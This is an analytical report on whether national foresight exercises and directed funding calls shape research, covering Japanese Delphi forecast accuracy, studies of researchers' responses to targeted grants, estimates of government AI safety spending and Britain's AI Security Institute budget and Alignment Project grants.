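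Meissner also found that companies used the exercises to make contacts and to influence long-term government policy. Firms seem to have influenced state funding more than the exercises influenced company research, although the promoters of foresight had hoped it would bring national priorities into company laboratories. In Ireland, for example, Intel and Ericsson helped decide what the state would fund.

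The boldest claim about industry comes from Canada. Harper quotes two foresight specialists, Jonathan Calof and Jack Smith, who say that an exercise on the oceans, begun in 2006, had reportedly brought "a significant increase in industry sales" by 2012. In the passage, they do not give a figure or compare participating firms with others. Sales of marine products could have risen for many other reasons. Even if the exercise did increase sales, a company can sell more without changing its research.

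### A correlation across 32 countries

Meissner also tried to measure whether foresight improves a country's innovation. Each country's most recent national study received a score from 0 to 1, based on eight equally weighted criteria: how well the study fed into policy, the standing and motives of whoever launched it, the involvement of interested groups, resources, past experience, methods, breadth of subject matter, and the independence of the responsible institution. Across 32 countries, these scores had a correlation of 0.687 with an international innovation index for 2006, so differences in foresight scores could account statistically for about 47 per cent of the differences in innovation.

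The correlation is strong, but it cannot show that foresight causes innovation. A country scores well if a powerful national body launches the study, qualified staff run it with a transparent budget, and the responsible institution is independent. These are signs of a rich country with a competent government, and such countries tend to be innovative whether or not they hold foresight exercises. They also have more research to plan, so innovation may lead to better foresight. Meissner accepts that the conditions for success may already have existed in the national system.

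The timing is a problem too. Innovation indices reflect education, patents and research spending that countries build up over decades, and Meissner compared a 2006 index with foresight studies that were mostly only a few years old. Countries like Sweden and Japan were strong innovators long before those studies.

The scores also fit poorly with the evidence on individual exercises. Sweden shared the top score of 0.88 with Ireland and South Korea, although Technopolis had found that Sweden's latest round had little influence on decisions. France scored 0.51, below Malta and Hungary, although Harper credits French foresight with considerable impact. The scores are probably a much better measure of how well governments organised their exercises than of the exercises' effects.

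A more convincing test would check over time whether innovation, or the mix of research subjects, changed faster in countries that took up foresight than in similar countries that did not. That would be hard now because nearly every industrialised country has tried foresight. Meissner concludes that nobody can yet scientifically prove its long-term benefit.

### When the advisers run the exercise

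Better surveys would not fix the most serious weakness in this evidence, which is that the people who lead foresight exercises often advise ministries anyway, as Havas and colleagues point out. Suppose a professor argues for a quantum computing programme on a foresight panel in March and again on a ministry's advisory committee in June. In the autumn the ministry announces the programme and cites the foresight report. Officials will truthfully tell an interviewer that the report influenced them, and the announcement's wording will match the report's. But the ministry might have acted on the professor's June advice even if the panel had never met.

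Asking more people does not help, because they are all describing the same overlap. In Sweden, officials and advisers were working on the foresight report, the Research Bill and a national innovation strategy at the same time, so similar ideas in any two of them prove little about which came first. Britain's Office of Science and Technology made a surprisingly frank admission on this point. Without foresight, it said, some or all of the successes "might very well have transpired in part or at a later date". (Havas and colleagues call it the American office, which must be a slip.)

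They reply that an idea in circulation differs from a vision that people have worked out together. A single expert's opinion may not reach a minister, whereas a broad group that has made a vision together regards it as its own and is more likely to carry it out, and to do so efficiently. On this view, foresight contributes the agreement, so it does not matter that every idea in the report was already familiar. If the agreement brings a good programme forward by three years, that is a real benefit, and the British office's words "at a later date" allow for it.

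The argument is plausible, but if it is right, governments should act on jointly made visions more often than on ordinary expert advice, and there is little sign of that in the programme evaluations. Hungarian ministries used the visions in their documents but carried out few of the recommendations. The Swedish participants may well have agreed with one another, but the civil servants who would have had to act had no stake in the result. Agreement also comes partly from people adopting the majority view, as the Japanese Delphi surveys showed, and commitment formed that way may not survive a budget cut.

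Futur tested the idea under better conditions, because ministry officials sat in the working groups and helped make the visions. The ministry then funded research on several of them, which is more than Sweden achieved, but its officials may have wanted to fund those subjects anyway. Involving the people who control the money probably gives a shared vision its best chance of being used, but it also makes it hardest to tell whether the vision changed their minds.

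## Hindsight checks on whether foresight named the right subjects

A foresight exercise that wins officials over does little good if it steers money to the wrong subjects. Harper notes that countries very rarely check the accuracy of their foresight, because the forecasts reach so far ahead, and that Japan is the exception. Since 1992, the organisers of Japan's five-yearly Delphi surveys have checked which forecasts in earlier surveys came true.

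### What counts as realised

A topic in a Japanese foresight survey is a short statement that something will be understood, developed, put to practical use or widely adopted. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) describes how 12 expert panels sorted the topics of the first five surveys into "fully realized", "partially realized" and "not realized". A topic was partially realised if only some of its contents had come about, or if it had come about from one point of view but not from others. On that basis, about 70 per cent had been realised. Because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived, the panels did not compare the forecast year with the actual one, so an invention that came 15 years late counted the same as one that came on time.

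Most of the topics in the 70 per cent were only partly realized. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how far each survey's topics had been realized about 20 years later.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
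| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics that came fully or partly true has stayed between 64 and 84 per cent, while the share that came fully true has dropped by almost two-thirds. The institute attributes the drop to later surveys having more topics about widespread adoption, which depends on society as much as on technology and which assessors tend to mark as partial. The forecast dates probably matter too. Respondents expected 24 per cent of the first survey's topics to come true within roughly ten years, but under 2 per cent of the fifth's, so many of the fifth's topics had barely reached their forecast dates when the panels assessed them.

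A rating of "partially realised" can mean very little. Respondents to the fifth survey expected AI that imitates the brain's thought processes by 2017, and a panel marked it as partially realised at the end of 2009. The panels also gave that rating to space tourism around the earth.

The 64 per cent for the first survey may also be too high. According to NISTEP, the assessors looked at 530 of its 644 topics. NISTEP's wording is unclear, but it seems to mean that they included every topic forecast for before about 1991, and later topics only if they had already come true. Counting the later topics that came true early, but leaving out the rest because they were not yet due, can only raise the rate. If none of the 114 missing topics had come true, the rate for the whole survey was about 53 per cent.

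The institute's latest check, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001 and again put the realisation rate at about 70 per cent. It used a more careful method, in which staff searched press releases and news reports for evidence, sent unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and then asked people with experience of earlier foresight exercises to settle the result. It also included 147 topics that the previous check had marked as unrealised, which should have lowered the rate. But a vaguely worded topic could still count as partially realised if it had come about "to some extent", and the people who made the final judgement had some reason to think well of foresight exercises.

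Nobody seems to have worked out what realization rate to expect from a list drawn up with less effort. Many topics are modest extensions of existing work, so a few well-read journalists might have done nearly as well. The rate also cannot show that Japan was right to fund a topic, since the technology could have been developed abroad or been of little use.

### Which fields did well

Yokoo found that health, medicine, life science, the environment and safety had high realisation rates when partial results counted. Information technology had the highest rate of full realisation, while transport and energy had low rates in general. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure and accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures in medicine. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space. In computing and communications, failures were often due to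 rival technologies. For example, respondents to the 1992 survey expected ISDN, a digital telephone network, to cover almost every country by 2004, but other ways of carrying data overtook it. Rival technologies explained around 30 per cent of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys.

Forecasts about information technology have a good record, even though other technologies often overtook the ones they named. Experts correctly foresaw that people would book hotels and search libraries over a network, and had said so since 1971 without using the word "internet". They were much worse at predicting which equipment would make this possible. A funder would therefore do better to pay for work toward a purpose than for a particular device.

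The method also handles sudden advances badly, because the published forecast is the median answer, which hides the views of a far-sighted minority. In the sixth survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first such clone, in February 1997, shortly after the experts had answered. Of the 46 life-science topics that experts in the fifth survey expected to be realized after 2010, 29 had come at least partly true by the end of 2009. Yokoo suspects that experts assume anything in life science must take a long time. Experts can also be too optimistic. The forecast date for preventing cancer from spreading within the body moved from 1993 in the second survey to 2007 or later in the fifth, and the ninth survey's forecast date for a drug to do this was 2023.

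### From the surveys to Japan's national plans

Since 1996 the Japanese government has written a Science and Technology Basic Plan every five years. The early surveys came before these plans, but NISTEP timed later ones to fit them. NISTEP says it ran the eighth survey to supply base material for the next plan, in direct contact with the government's top science council. The 2019 survey had the same purpose for the 2021–2025 plan, and the latest one for the 2026–2030 plan.

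These are the organisers' intentions, and they do not show which priorities the planners would have chosen without a survey, but the link is close enough for an omission to matter. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched all the surveys for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and found 14 topics in 1992, one in 2005, none in 2010, six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. The search would miss a machine learning topic that used neither term, so the zero may overstate the gap. But the 2010 survey came just before the 2011–2015 plan, and the next survey's AI panel dated the field's revival to about 2010. The realisation rate cannot reflect such a gap, because assessors check only the topics that the panels thought of.

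### What the experts expected of AI

The AI panel for the 2015 survey chose nine topics and left out whether AI would surpass human experts, preferring subjects with a more direct effect on daily life and industry. NISTEP's *Survey Results for ICT and Analytics* shows that respondents expected robots for dangerous skilled work to be technically possible by about 2023–2025, and AI that develops as a child does to be in use by 2037. On average, they thought a system able to understand 90 per cent of a television drama was already well on the way, although the panel said this needed very advanced interpretation of human behaviour. They expected about 95 per cent of the computing topics to be technically possible before 2025. The survey asked about the period up to 2050, but NISTEP concluded that even experts cannot judge this field with confidence more than 10 to 15 years ahead.

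The next survey, which experts answered between February and June 2019, had more specific statements. For each one, NISTEP's *11th Science and Technology Foresight: Preliminary Delphi Results* (2019) gives a median date for when the technology would work somewhere in the world, at least in a laboratory, and another for when people in Japan would be able to use it.

| Topic in the 2019 survey | Works somewhere | In use in Japan | Position in late 2026 |
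|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation that feels natural to people | 2028 | 2030 | In wide use since ChatGPT, released in late 2022 |
| Generated text, images and sound that seem natural | 2027 | 2029 | In wide use |
| Automatic writing, debugging and testing of programs | 2029 | 2032 | In daily use at software companies |
| Secretarial work, including reports, meetings and budgets | 2027 | 2030 | Available for drafting and scheduling |
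| Social agreement on how people and machines should live together, with new laws | 2035 | 2035 | Not reached |

The experts' forecast for conversation was several years too late, since the technology reached the public less than four years after they answered. Their error on programming was probably similar, although that topic also included a single place to find all the world's open-source software, so a strict assessor might still mark it as only partly realized. The secretarial forecast looks about right.

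A future accuracy check will almost certainly count the first four rows as realised, but the survey would still have been a poor guide for a research funder in 2019. Respondents ranked the generation of text, images and sound ninth in importance to Japan among the 11 data science and AI topics, and ranked extracting information from ordinary documents and conversations first. A minister who allocated money by those scores would have given low priority to the work that soon changed the field most.

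The topic closest to AI safety was social agreement, and respondents gave it the latest date of any AI topic in the table. Of these respondents, 68 per cent wanted legislation for it, 62 per cent wanted attention to ethical and social issues, and 44 per cent wanted more research money. The 2015 panel left out measures for the arrival of AI that surpasses humans, which did not become a topic until the 2025 survey. Kishimoto and Tomizawa report that the new topic scored 78 out of 100 for importance, behind topics such as using AI to design infrastructure.

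### Two British failures

POST singled out nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, as handicapped by its absence from the British priority lists of 1995. POST's summary gives no figure for the bids lost. Panel members admitted that the process of setting priorities was somewhat subjective and depended on who sat on the panels and how much time they had.

Nanotechnology was already known, since IBM researchers had spelled out the company's name in single atoms in 1989. It could have belonged to several of the 15 British panels, including those on materials, chemicals, electronics and health, but each panel probably had stronger candidates. POST suggested that a later exercise should look at interdisciplinary subjects that the first had served badly. Leaving out nanotechnology did harm mainly because competitions such as the Foresight Challenge accepted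 only listed subjects. It would have done much less harm if they had kept some money for good proposals outside the lists.

Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention, the project to which Foresight later linked about £60 million of research funding, had the right subject but an outdated picture of it. Its findings were largely settled by 2003, a year before publication. Until then, the typical attacker was a hacker who broke into a prominent website to build a reputation. But organised criminals, often abroad, were starting to steal bank details and personal data from large numbers of ordinary people while staying hidden so they could continue. Someone in the financial sector and an academic made this criticism to Foresight's reviewers.

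Cyber Trust's scenarios looked 15 years ahead, in an industry that generally plans for the next six months to a year. Its broad conclusions lasted. Reviewers still thought the main themes relevant in 2009, and better training and governance were as useful against quiet theft as against conspicuous break-ins. But its description of the threat went out of date, and researchers need an accurate description when they choose what to defend against.

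### How often to revise a list

Five years is too long to keep the detailed part of an AI priority list unchanged. The 2019 forecast for conversation failed in less than four years. For the latest Japanese survey, NISTEP's 2024 call for participants scheduled the first questionnaire for June and July 2024, with about 836 topics already fixed. The final report came out in March 2026, by which time officials must have largely finished the plan for 2026–2030, though they could use the survey answers from 2025. When that plan ends, its expert forecasts will be more than six years old.

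Other fields also change quickly enough to matter. NISTEP counted 459 new topics among the 1,072 in the sixth survey, and another 233 that the organisers had altered since the survey five years earlier. Importance ratings can change faster. Koiwai (2026), a science journalist, reports that the rating for a portable infection sensor rose from 1.00 to 1.44, on a scale from −2 to 2, between 2019 and a follow-up survey in 2021, during the Covid pandemic. Battery recycling and flood control lead the latest ranking, and only one of its top five topics, protecting control systems and connected devices from intruders, was in the 2021 top ten.

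Japanese institutions have shortened their cycles. The second to fourth Basic Plans picked subjects for five years of priority support, but under the fifth and sixth the government used annual strategies, according to the science ministry's *Research Support Based on the Designation of Important Technology Areas* (2025). In the winter of 2020–21, NISTEP began a yearly survey of what experts are watching, partly to reduce the time lag in its main exercise. The Center for Research and Development Strategy, a government-funded think tank, published editions of its AI research strategy in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and explained in *New Trends in Artificial Intelligence Research 2025* (2025) that the field had moved too fast for the previous edition. In 1997, POST suggested that Britain re-examine three or four areas a year. At that rate a full round of 15 sectors takes four or five years, so a field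 that changes as fast as AI would need several reviews in each round.

Changing the list every year also causes problems. A doctoral student needs three or four years on one subject, and the swing in the Japanese ratings towards infection sensors and then towards floods suggests that experts partly follow the news. The safest arrangement is probably to keep a broad aim, such as preventing serious harm from AI, for five years or more, and to rewrite the specific calls under it every year or two. No one appears to have compared different intervals, so "every year or two" is a judgement from a handful of cases. Some of the money should also stay open to proposals that fit no current call, because even an annual review would have missed a subject that none of its panels considered their own.

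## Studies of how researchers respond when funders target a subject

Even well-chosen funding calls change a research portfolio only if scientists do different work in response. The foresight evaluations barely covered this, but economists and science-policy researchers have studied it by following scientists who win directed calls and comparing their publications with those of similar scientists. Their results apply whether or not a call came out of a foresight exercise, because scientists face the same choice either way.

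### The price of a change of subject

The best-known study is *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers. It looks at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH gives out responsive-mode grants through open competitions, and it also issues directed calls, which typically set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours.

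Myers first measured how far each call was from each scientist's earlier publications, using the software that suggests related articles at the US National Library of Medicine. It gives two documents a high score when they share many rare terms. Of the 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, only about one in 1,800 led to an application. Myers used these choices to estimate how much more money a call had to offer to make up for being further from a scientist's own subject.

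A richer call attracts more applicants, and the extra competition puts some scientists off, which complicates the estimate. Because nobody can observe how many rivals a scientist expected, Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying, added up the chances for each call, and used the total in the model as the expected competition. In the versions that account for expected competition, Myers's appendix shows that being one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread in the data) closer to the subject raised the chance of applying three to six times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the closest 1 per cent was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

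*The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, reprints the summary of Myers's working paper, which estimated that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That is a small shift. Myers's example is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The nearest next project seems to be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and an average one a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The virologist would need a fourfold rise in expected funding to choose the average project over the nearest one.

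In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, written for a general audience, Myers (2019) gave a different figure, about $4 million for a 30 per cent change of subject. The two figures are roughly compatible. The average grant in one of Myers's samples cost about $400,000 in its first year and $1.9 million over its life, which implies a length of nearly five years, so an extra $1 million a year over that period comes to nearly $5 million.

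These prices may be too high for other settings. The NIH did not vary the sums at random, and its staff told Myers that they used directed calls to fill "portfolio gaps", meaning subjects that scientists had neglected. If the NIH offered larger sums for less attractive subjects, the estimates would understate the effect of money. The calls also seldom recurred, so a scientist who moved could not count on a second grant in the new field. A programme that promised ten years of calls might move people more cheaply, though Myers had no such programme to study. Biomedical scientists also have equipment to replace, and single items often cost more than $100,000.

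First-year awards from the NIH's directed calls were about 8 per cent larger than open awards in the same area and year, and about 22 per cent larger when Myers compared grants held by the same scientist. Both figures are far below a fourfold premium, and premiums this small mostly attract scientists whose work is already close to the call's subject.

### What the winners did

Myers studied what the grants achieved by comparing winners with losers whose proposals were equally good. This is possible because a panel of specialists scores each NIH application, but the application then competes for one institute's money in one year. One of two proposals with the same score can therefore be funded while the other is rejected because its institute had a tighter budget.

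Winners of directed calls published more than comparable unsuccessful applicants, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. This is good evidence that directed funding changes what researchers study, and that the change lasts about as long as the funding.

Myers found no loss of quality. With all the statistical controls, winning a grant raised the standing of the journals in which a scientist published by about 7 per cent, for both directed and open grants. Journal standing is a crude measure, but it would probably have shown a sharp fall in quality. The 2018 summary described the costs and benefits of directed and open research as "quite similar". The published version is more favourable to directed calls. It suggests that their extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. A funder could also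 get some of that benefit by giving the same scientists larger open grants, but the scientists would then choose the subject.

### Later evidence from Europe and from energy research

British evidence matches Myers's findings on how long the effect lasts. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched holders of thematic grants, where the funder proposes the aims, with holders of responsive-mode grants. Their sample was 10,475 people in physics, engineering and bioscience. They sorted each person's papers into topics using citations between papers, and compared the mix before, during and after the grant. Thematic grant-holders changed their interests more, but both groups tended to drift back to their old subjects when the grants ended.

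Evidence from Norwegian and Swiss grants is less encouraging for funders. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) study *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* compared the publications of scientists with targeted and untargeted grants and found no clear evidence that targeted money led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic. Changes were gradual and similar in size for both kinds of grant. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant did have a more distinctive subject, but the rest of the same scientists' work changed subject much less.

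One explanation is that scientists acknowledge the funder of a targeted call in whichever of their papers fit it, including some they would have written anyway. RoRI points to the variety of programmes that funders call "targeted", many of which may not have aimed to change what researchers study. RoRI also counted only publications, so it would have missed work that led only to a contract or a patent.

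Programmes that deliberately recruit scientists from outside a field seem to draw more of them into it. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared American scientists who had won energy grants with matched controls. After funding, the winners' research moved closer to the topic of the grant than the controls' did. The shift was largest under the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a federal agency that aims to bring new scientists into clean energy, and smaller under the National Science Foundation's general calls. Some scientists who applied to ARPA-E had probably already decided to move, and matching on past publications cannot remove that difference.

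### Newcomers or people already in the field

It is less clear that funders should want to attract researchers from other fields. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that researchers who change topics in response to targeted funding could produce less influential work, and it endorses an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a subject is to give resources to people already working on it. Other researchers have described a "pivot penalty", in which a paper has less impact the further its authors have moved from their previous work. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data supporting this idea but thought that the benefits of moving were under-explored and that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the penalty.

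*Become a better you* (2021), however, found that among more than 14,000 scientists, mostly or entirely physicists, those who changed direction more were likelier to gain citations, and gained more of them, while their output stayed about the same. But these scientists generally chose when and where to move. Some presumably left a declining subject for a fashionable one, where papers attract more citations whatever their quality. Someone who moves because a grant requires it is in a worse position, so the penalty is probably the better guide to the effects of a directed call.

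Scientists already in the field cost less to attract and are productive immediately, but they are also the most likely to have done the work without the funding call. Newcomers add more to the subject, but they cost more to attract and bring some risk to quality.

### What £20 million a year buys

Suppose a government sets up a fund of £20 million a year for AI safety research, and one researcher costs £250,000 a year, including pay, computing and university overheads. The fund would then pay for 80 researchers each year.

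Relabelling is the first thing that reduces how much new research a fund adds. Some winners will carry on with their existing work under a new name, like the chemists who called theirs photonics, and the fund will then pay for researcher-years that the country already had.

| Share of the work that is relabelled | Relabelled researcher-years | New researcher-years | Cost to the fund of each new one |
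|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | £250,000 |
| A quarter | 20 | 60 | £333,000 |
| Half | 40 | 40 | £500,000 |
| Three quarters | 60 | 20 | £1,000,000 |

The relabelled money may still increase total research by freeing an older grant for other work, while the amount of research on the target subject stays the same.

There seems to be no direct measurement of how much funded work is existing research relabelled to fit the funder's subject, but several studies suggest that project descriptions change more easily than research does. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared European Union and NIH programmes that tried to move health research closer to patients. The descriptions of funded projects shifted clearly, but less of that shift appeared in the resulting publications. The study attributes this gap to constraints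 on how health knowledge is produced. That may be right, since a scientist can sincerely promise patient research and then find that laboratory work has to come first, but relabelling would produce the same gap.

The official count can also fall while the research goes on. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines NIH grants whose public summaries changed after reviews of awards in 2025. Edits removed the names of minority populations from the summaries, which the government uses to count minority health research, so the count fell further than the research did. Other records of what the projects did changed less than the summaries. A ministry that measures its AI safety portfolio by searching grant summaries for words could undercount or overcount the research in the same way. Reading a sample of the resulting papers would be a slower but better check.

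### Work that would have happened anyway

Some of the work that is actually new to the subject would have found another funder. At the NIH, scientists whose proposals failed in a directed call could revise them and submit them to the open competition. Many unsuccessful applicants to Britain's Foresight Challenge also found money elsewhere. If a quarter of the 40 new researcher-years in the middle case would have happened without the fund, the fund's additionality is 30 researcher-years.

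*The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice* covers 65,000 grants from seven British research councils and fifteen Danish funders, and finds that the output of targeted schemes overlaps with that of grants whose subjects the researchers chose. Funders may be picking subjects that scientists already favour, or scientists may be interpreting each call to suit their own interests. Either way, a good part of the targeted money pays for research similar to what scientists choose for themselves.

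Money for one subject can also crowd out others by drawing people or funds away from them. Myers's results imply that one-off calls do little of this, because few scientists move far from their existing work to answer them. A long boom may do more. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) estimates the number of computer science academics in each area from their publications. The number in AI nearly doubled in a decade, while the numbers in theory and in computer systems stayed roughly level and then dipped between 2023 and 2024. The paper calls this a possible "siphon effect". One year's dip is weak evidence, and a theorist who starts publishing at AI conferences would appear to have changed fields even if the work was much the same. If the effect is real, it began before any public AI safety fund of this size could have caused it.

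### When there are too few people to hire

The remaining loss comes from higher pay. If few people can do the research and training more takes years, a new fund makes employers bid against one another for the same staff. Suppose this raises the full cost of a researcher-year by 10 per cent, from £250,000 to £275,000, which means a pay rise of 25 per cent if pay is £100,000 of the original cost. The £20 million then buys about 73 researcher-years instead of 80, and the number of additional researcher-years falls from 30 to 27.

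The higher price also affects other employers of these researchers. If other fixed budgets were already paying for 300 researcher-years on the subject, the same rise cuts that to 273. The loss of 27 cancels the fund's entire gain, so the £20 million mainly raises existing researchers' pay. These numbers give an unusually bleak outcome, and higher pay should eventually attract more people into the field. The effect depends on how quickly that happens, which the grant studies above cannot show because they tracked publications.

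A shortage of researchers is likely in AI because universities and companies compete for the same people. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Public grant-holders are therefore unlikely to outbid companies for researchers.

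Researchers' moves from universities to companies matter for research as well as for the wage bill. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of the literature, summarises work by Jurowetzki and colleagues on 143,000 AI researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. These moves were becoming more common, and after moving, researchers published work that was less cited, less novel and less disruptive, meaning less likely to displace the work it built on. Companies may keep their best results secret, so part of the decline could be in what researchers publish rather than in the quality of their research, but that would still be a loss for a public research portfolio.

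*Research Integrity and Academic Authority* adds that corporate AI research tends to concentrate on alignment and pre-release testing, and gives less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. A public fund would therefore face more competition from companies for alignment researchers than for people who study harms after release.

Paying for doctoral students avoids most of the switching costs that Myers measured, since they have no established subject to leave. But if the 70 per cent figure held for them, a fund would have to train about 33 to keep ten outside industry, although some of the others might do safety research in companies. Myers also proposed grants solely to let established scientists change the focus of their laboratories, and knew of no funder that offered them. For AI safety, such a grant could pay a specialist in software verification or statistics to retrain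 for a year or two before any results were due.

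## What governments now spend on AI safety research

A fund of £20 million a year would equal a third of the planned budget of Britain's AI Security Institute and nearly three times the budget of its American counterpart. Funding for these two bodies is the easiest public spending on AI safety research to find, because each has its own budget line. Research councils, health ministries and general science funds also pay for such research, usually without labelling it as safety.

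### Counting AI research

Even total government spending on AI research is hard to calculate, because budgets are organised by institution rather than subject. For *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects*, the OECD used text-mining software to search project records for a list of key terms. The records came from 13 funding databases in eight member countries and the European Union. The OECD then estimated how much each funder spent on AI, whichever ministry the money came from.

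Spending totals depend on what analysts include, and at least three recent ones exist for the United States. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives one in its *Innovation Lightbulb*, and Stanford University's HAI institute gives another in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). For *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contracts for the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

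| Count of US federal spending | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Non-defence AI research and development, fiscal 2025 | About $3.3 billion |
| Stanford HAI | AI-related grants, contracts and similar agreements, 2024 | About $5.9 billion |
| Denford and colleagues | New AI contracts, September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion committed |

The third total mostly covers purchases of AI products and services for the armed forces, so it is a poor measure of research spending. Those contracts would be worth $91.8 billion if the government used every option in them, and the Defense Department accounts for 98.9 per cent of that amount. The Stanford total is closer to a measure of research spending because it includes $5 billion in grants. But about 40 per cent of the grant money came from the Department of Health and Human Services, so a large part of the grant money probably paid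 for medical research that uses AI as a tool.

Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. For Europe, Stanford HAI counted only contracts because there is no systematic data on grants, and many of its figures are a contract's maximum value rather than the amount spent. Its UK total of $1.6 billion for 2013–2024 therefore excludes research council grants, which fund most university research on AI in Britain.

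### Why the safety share is harder to count

Terms like "machine learning" and "neural network" rarely appear in a grant summary that has nothing to do with AI. Safety terms are much less distinctive. Geneticists align DNA sequences, engineers test the robustness of bridges, and almost any drug trial summary mentions "safety". Searching only among AI projects removes many of these false matches, but it would still include a hospital project that promises a safe and interpretable diagnostic tool. It would also miss some safety projects because their summaries are about economics or the mathematics of training.

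Keyword searches can also overcount grants on rare topics such as AI safety. Suppose a country has 10,000 research grants, 1,000 of them on AI, and a search finds 80 per cent of the AI grants and wrongly picks up 3 per cent of the others. Officials would report 800 + 270 = 1,070 AI grants, which is close to the truth. Now suppose they search a separate set of 10,000 AI grants for safety work, with the same error rates, and 200 of them really concern safety. They would find 160 of those and wrongly pick up 294 others. The official count would be 454, more than twice the real number, and almost two-thirds of the grants counted would be about something else.

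The 2 per cent in this example is realistic. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2 per cent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. That period ended just as ChatGPT appeared, so the share may be quite different now. It is also a share of papers, not spending. If the same share applied to spending, safety would have received about $66 million of the $3.3 billion the US government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025.

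### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has the largest public programme with a published budget. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and employs more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before their release, briefs British and allied officials on the risks, does its own research and awards grants.

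DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. According to a footnote, the £240 million for those four years is meant to maintain current operations. The institute's budget was therefore due to fall slightly and then stay flat in cash terms, while the department's total research budget was to grow faster than inflation. The £240 million is 0.4 per cent of the £58.5 billion that DSIT expected to spend on research over the four years.

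Ministers changed the plan a year later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, published on 24 October 2026, promised the institute an additional £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The Treasury did not say what period the money would cover. If the institute spends it over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Over a longer period, the annual increase would be smaller.

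John Healey, the chancellor, presented the Budget four days later, with a larger headline figure. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), a report for the newspaper City AM, put the package at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The Treasury's own "AI Security" heading covers £415 million.

| Item under "AI Security" | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Using AI to detect biological threats; disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
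| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research on their risks, technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI for cyber defence |

Only the institute's £120 million, or 29 per cent of the £415 million, is clearly for studying AI systems and preventing harm from them. The other three items mostly pay for using AI against germs and hackers. It is reasonable to call them security spending, because they could reduce the damage if someone used AI to design a pathogen or break into a power grid. But quoting £415 million or £700 million as Britain's new money for AI safety research overstates it several-fold.

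### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, a directed call for alignment research that opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, issued in February 2026, gives the same number of projects and a total of £27 million. The average award is therefore about £450,000, and awards range from £50,000 to £1 million.

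At most 7.5 per cent of applicants succeeded, a slightly higher rate than in the Foresight Challenge of 1996. In both cases, heavy demand is weak evidence that many good researchers were waiting for funding.

The institute described three of the projects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying incentive theory to controlling AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict than those of the usual methods. Silverstein had already helped develop the method, so the grant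 may partly fund work that was already under way.

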